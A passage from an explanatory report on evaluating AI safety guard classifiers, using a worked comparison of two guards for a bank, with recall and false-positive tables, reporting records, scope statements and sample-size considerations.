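| | Harmful, out-of-policy | 8/50, 16% (8–29) | 9/50, 18% (10–31) |
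| | Benign | 15/600, 2.5% (1.5–4.1) | 27/600, 4.5% (3.1–6.5) |
| Prospective, finance | Harmful, in-policy | 146/200, 73% (66–79) | 180/200, 90% (85–93) |
| | Harmful, out-of-policy | 8/50, 16% (8–29) | 9/50, 18% (10–31) |
| | Benign | 15/400, 3.8% (2.3–6.1) | 43/400, 10.8% (8.1–14.2) |

The two policies happen to cover the same harms, so one set of scope labels serves both guards.

Different cells permit different conclusions:

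| Cells | What they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| K, in-policy | Alder has learned K's labels well | Which guard is better on unfamiliar prompts |
| K, out-of-policy | Alder flags many harms in K that its own policy doesn't mention | Whether it would flag them elsewhere |
| K, benign | Neither guard flags many of K's benign prompts | Alder's false-positive rate on unfamiliar prompts |
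| U, in-policy | The guards do about equally well on U's chat prompts | Whether exposure helped either guard, and whether Birch's lead in finance is real |
| U, out-of-policy | Both guards miss most of these harms | Which guard misses fewer |
| U, benign | The two false-positive rates are similar | Small differences, especially in finance |
| Prospective, in-policy | Birch catches more covered harms in both domains, at these thresholds | Whether it would still lead at the same false-positive rate |
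| Prospective, out-of-policy | The bank needs another safeguard for these harms | Which guard misses fewer |
| Prospective, benign | Birch raises more false alarms, especially in finance | The rate on traffic with a different mix of benign prompts |

Alder's out-of-policy recall on K is 73%, compared with 16% to 25% in the other groups. This is probably because training on the sibling split led Alder to flag harms that K's annotators considered unsafe, even when Alder's own policy doesn't cover them. But K's out-of-policy items may also be more obviously unsafe than those in the other groups.

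Over the whole prospective test, Birch catches 462 of the 600 harmful prompts (77%) and Alder catches 408 (68%). If Birch alone caught 84 prompts and Alder alone caught 30, the paired 95% interval for Birch's 9-point lead would run from about 6 to 12 points. Birch also flags more benign prompts (7.0% versus 3.0%).

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the bank's traffic. If 2% of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the classifiers' test rates hold on that traffic, Alder would catch 136 harmful prompts and raise 294 false alarms, while Birch would catch 154 and raise 686. Choosing Birch over Alder would therefore add about 22 false alarms for each additional harmful prompt caught.

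### The minimum record for each number

Every number needs a record that lets a reader check what it measures. This is the record for Alder's 98% on K:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guard version and date | Alder 2.1, hash of the weights, run on 14 September 2026 |
| Policy text | Developer's policy of 3 August 2026, with the laboratory's added rule for applying it to prompts |
| Dataset version | K, release 2, test split, in-policy harmful items |
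| Exposure status and evidence | Known: the model card lists K's training split |
| Operating point | Developer's default threshold of 0.5, fixed before the run |
| Harness | Name and version of the code, Alder's own template, unusable outputs counted as passes |
| Counts | 351 flagged, 9 passed, none unusable |
| Interval | 95.3–98.7%, Wilson, 95% |
| Who ran it and who paid | Run by an independent laboratory, paid for by the bank |

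Mozilla's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* already covers several of these fields. The exposure field needs at least three possible values: "known", "none found" and "unknown". "None found" should come with a description of the search.

The version matters because a developer may sell a different model from the one it tested. Goehausen and Sousa say that the deployed version of Gate has extra training on internal data, so its results may differ from the published ones. Their paper also sets a good example by giving the number of items and an interval for each dataset, flagging datasets with fewer than 200 items, and listing areas it doesn't cover, including legal, clinical and financial text.

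Most published evaluations omit details needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for AI models and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside testers gave 16.6% on average. The collection covers AI models generally, so reporting in guard papers may be more or less complete.

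Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists what a study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the list has 30 items, including the cut-off for a positive result, the handling of missing results and confidence intervals. A guard resembles a diagnostic test because it also turns a score into a positive or negative verdict. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) is a later version for tests that use AI.

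People may not follow a reporting checklist, though. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 radiology articles from 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% included the table of test results against true diagnoses, the medical equivalent of a guard's confusion matrix, and fewer than 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results. Software that displays scores only alongside their counts would probably work better than another checklist.

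### The 2026 proposal for scope statements

A proposal from May 2026 offers a model for stating what a result covers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want a major machine-learning conference to require a scope statement for certain safety claims. The statement has four parts, which translate to guards fairly easily:

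| Part of the proposed statement | What a guard's tester would report |
|---|---|
| The system evaluated | The guard's version, policy and threshold |
| The environment | Offline prompts, live traffic or a protected copy of the live service |
| The components present | The guard alone, or with the assistant's refusals, other filters and human review |
| The uncertainty | Label errors and differences between the test and real use |

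If the statement is missing or inadequate, the claim counts as "scope-limited", however much other evidence the paper discloses. A claim is also scope-limited if the paper doesn't specify whether the test took place offline or in production. For guards, this rule would stop a developer from presenting recall on a public benchmark as the protection a working service will get.

The proposal wouldn't formally apply to most guard papers. It covers only normative claims, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release, and only those about highly capable general-purpose models. These are mainly models above a training-compute threshold or models whose papers report tests of dangerous capabilities. A descriptive claim such as "Alder has a recall of 68% on this test" is therefore not covered. The proposal does include claims that a mitigation is adequate, so it would probably cover "Alder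 makes this frontier model safe to release".

The four parts also leave out whether the guard was exposed to the test, which harmful items its policy covers, and who paid, all of which need to be reported with guard results. A tester could use the scope statement for the whole evaluation and the minimum record for each number in it.

Official guidance doesn't yet fill this gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on benchmark tests, with a section on analysing and reporting results, but it concerns language models and agents, not guards in particular. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

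### Are divided results too hard to use?

The bank in the example has to choose one guard, which is hard to do from a table with 30 entries. Reuel and colleagues found the same difficulty when they interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The policy specialists all said that policymakers need clear conclusions because they have little time to work through technical details. Evaluation Cards therefore opens with a plain-language summary, and readers can switch to a research view of the same records.

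The bank can simplify the decision by choosing one primary measure before it sees the results. For example, it might pick the guard with the highest total recall on the prospective test among those with a false-positive rate below a set limit. If the limit is 5%, the bank picks Alder, because Birch's rate is 7.0%. If the limit is 10%, both guards qualify, even at the top of their intervals, and the bank picks Birch. The bank can still use the other cells to find problems, such as Birch's false alarms in finance, without reconsidering the primary measure.

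This approach has support in general guidance on testing AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that evaluators should define their purpose before running a test. It gives the example of a hiring tool, where a company might prefer recall to avoid missing strong candidates or precision to filter out weak ones. (The document excludes tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it supports the principle but not this particular layout.)

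No single primary measure suits every buyer, so a public leaderboard could let each reader set a false-positive limit and domain weights, and rank the guards by those settings. An average may look simpler because the leaderboard's developer has already made these choices for everyone.

Small samples are a more serious problem. The finance part of benchmark U has only 20 out-of-policy harmful items, and Alder's recall on them could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Combining them with other items would give a narrower interval, but it would be for recall on the combined set, so the bank would still know very little about Alder's performance on those harms.

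Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many examples are needed to give each group its own guarantee. They studied systems that act only when they are confident enough. Suppose 95% of a system's actions are correct, and a tester wants to show that at least 90% are. To have an 80% chance of showing this for one group, the tester needs 179 examples of actions. With 50 groups, each needs 450, because the tester has to allow for 50 chances of a wrong guarantee. If only 91% of actions are correct, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. Dividing the results into groups therefore requires more examples, but the number can rise far more when a system barely meets the standard.

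Merging small groups helps if the tester chooses which ones to merge before seeing the test results. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, the best possible groupings raised the share of traffic with a guarantee by 16 points over a simple method that balanced group sizes. Choosing groupings directly from limited data gained only half a point on average, because this tended to select groupings that looked good by chance. Using separate data to make the final choice gained 6 points. The bank could sensibly merge the out-of-policy items across domains in advance and collect more items only for the cells that could change its decision.

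NIST's AI 800-3 report uses generalised linear mixed models, which can analyse many groups of items together and use data from the other groups to inform estimates for small ones. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, the report finds that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The bank could use one to estimate Birch's recall on a rare kind of fraud, but the estimate would depend on the assumption that the guard's performance on rare kinds is related to its performance on common ones.
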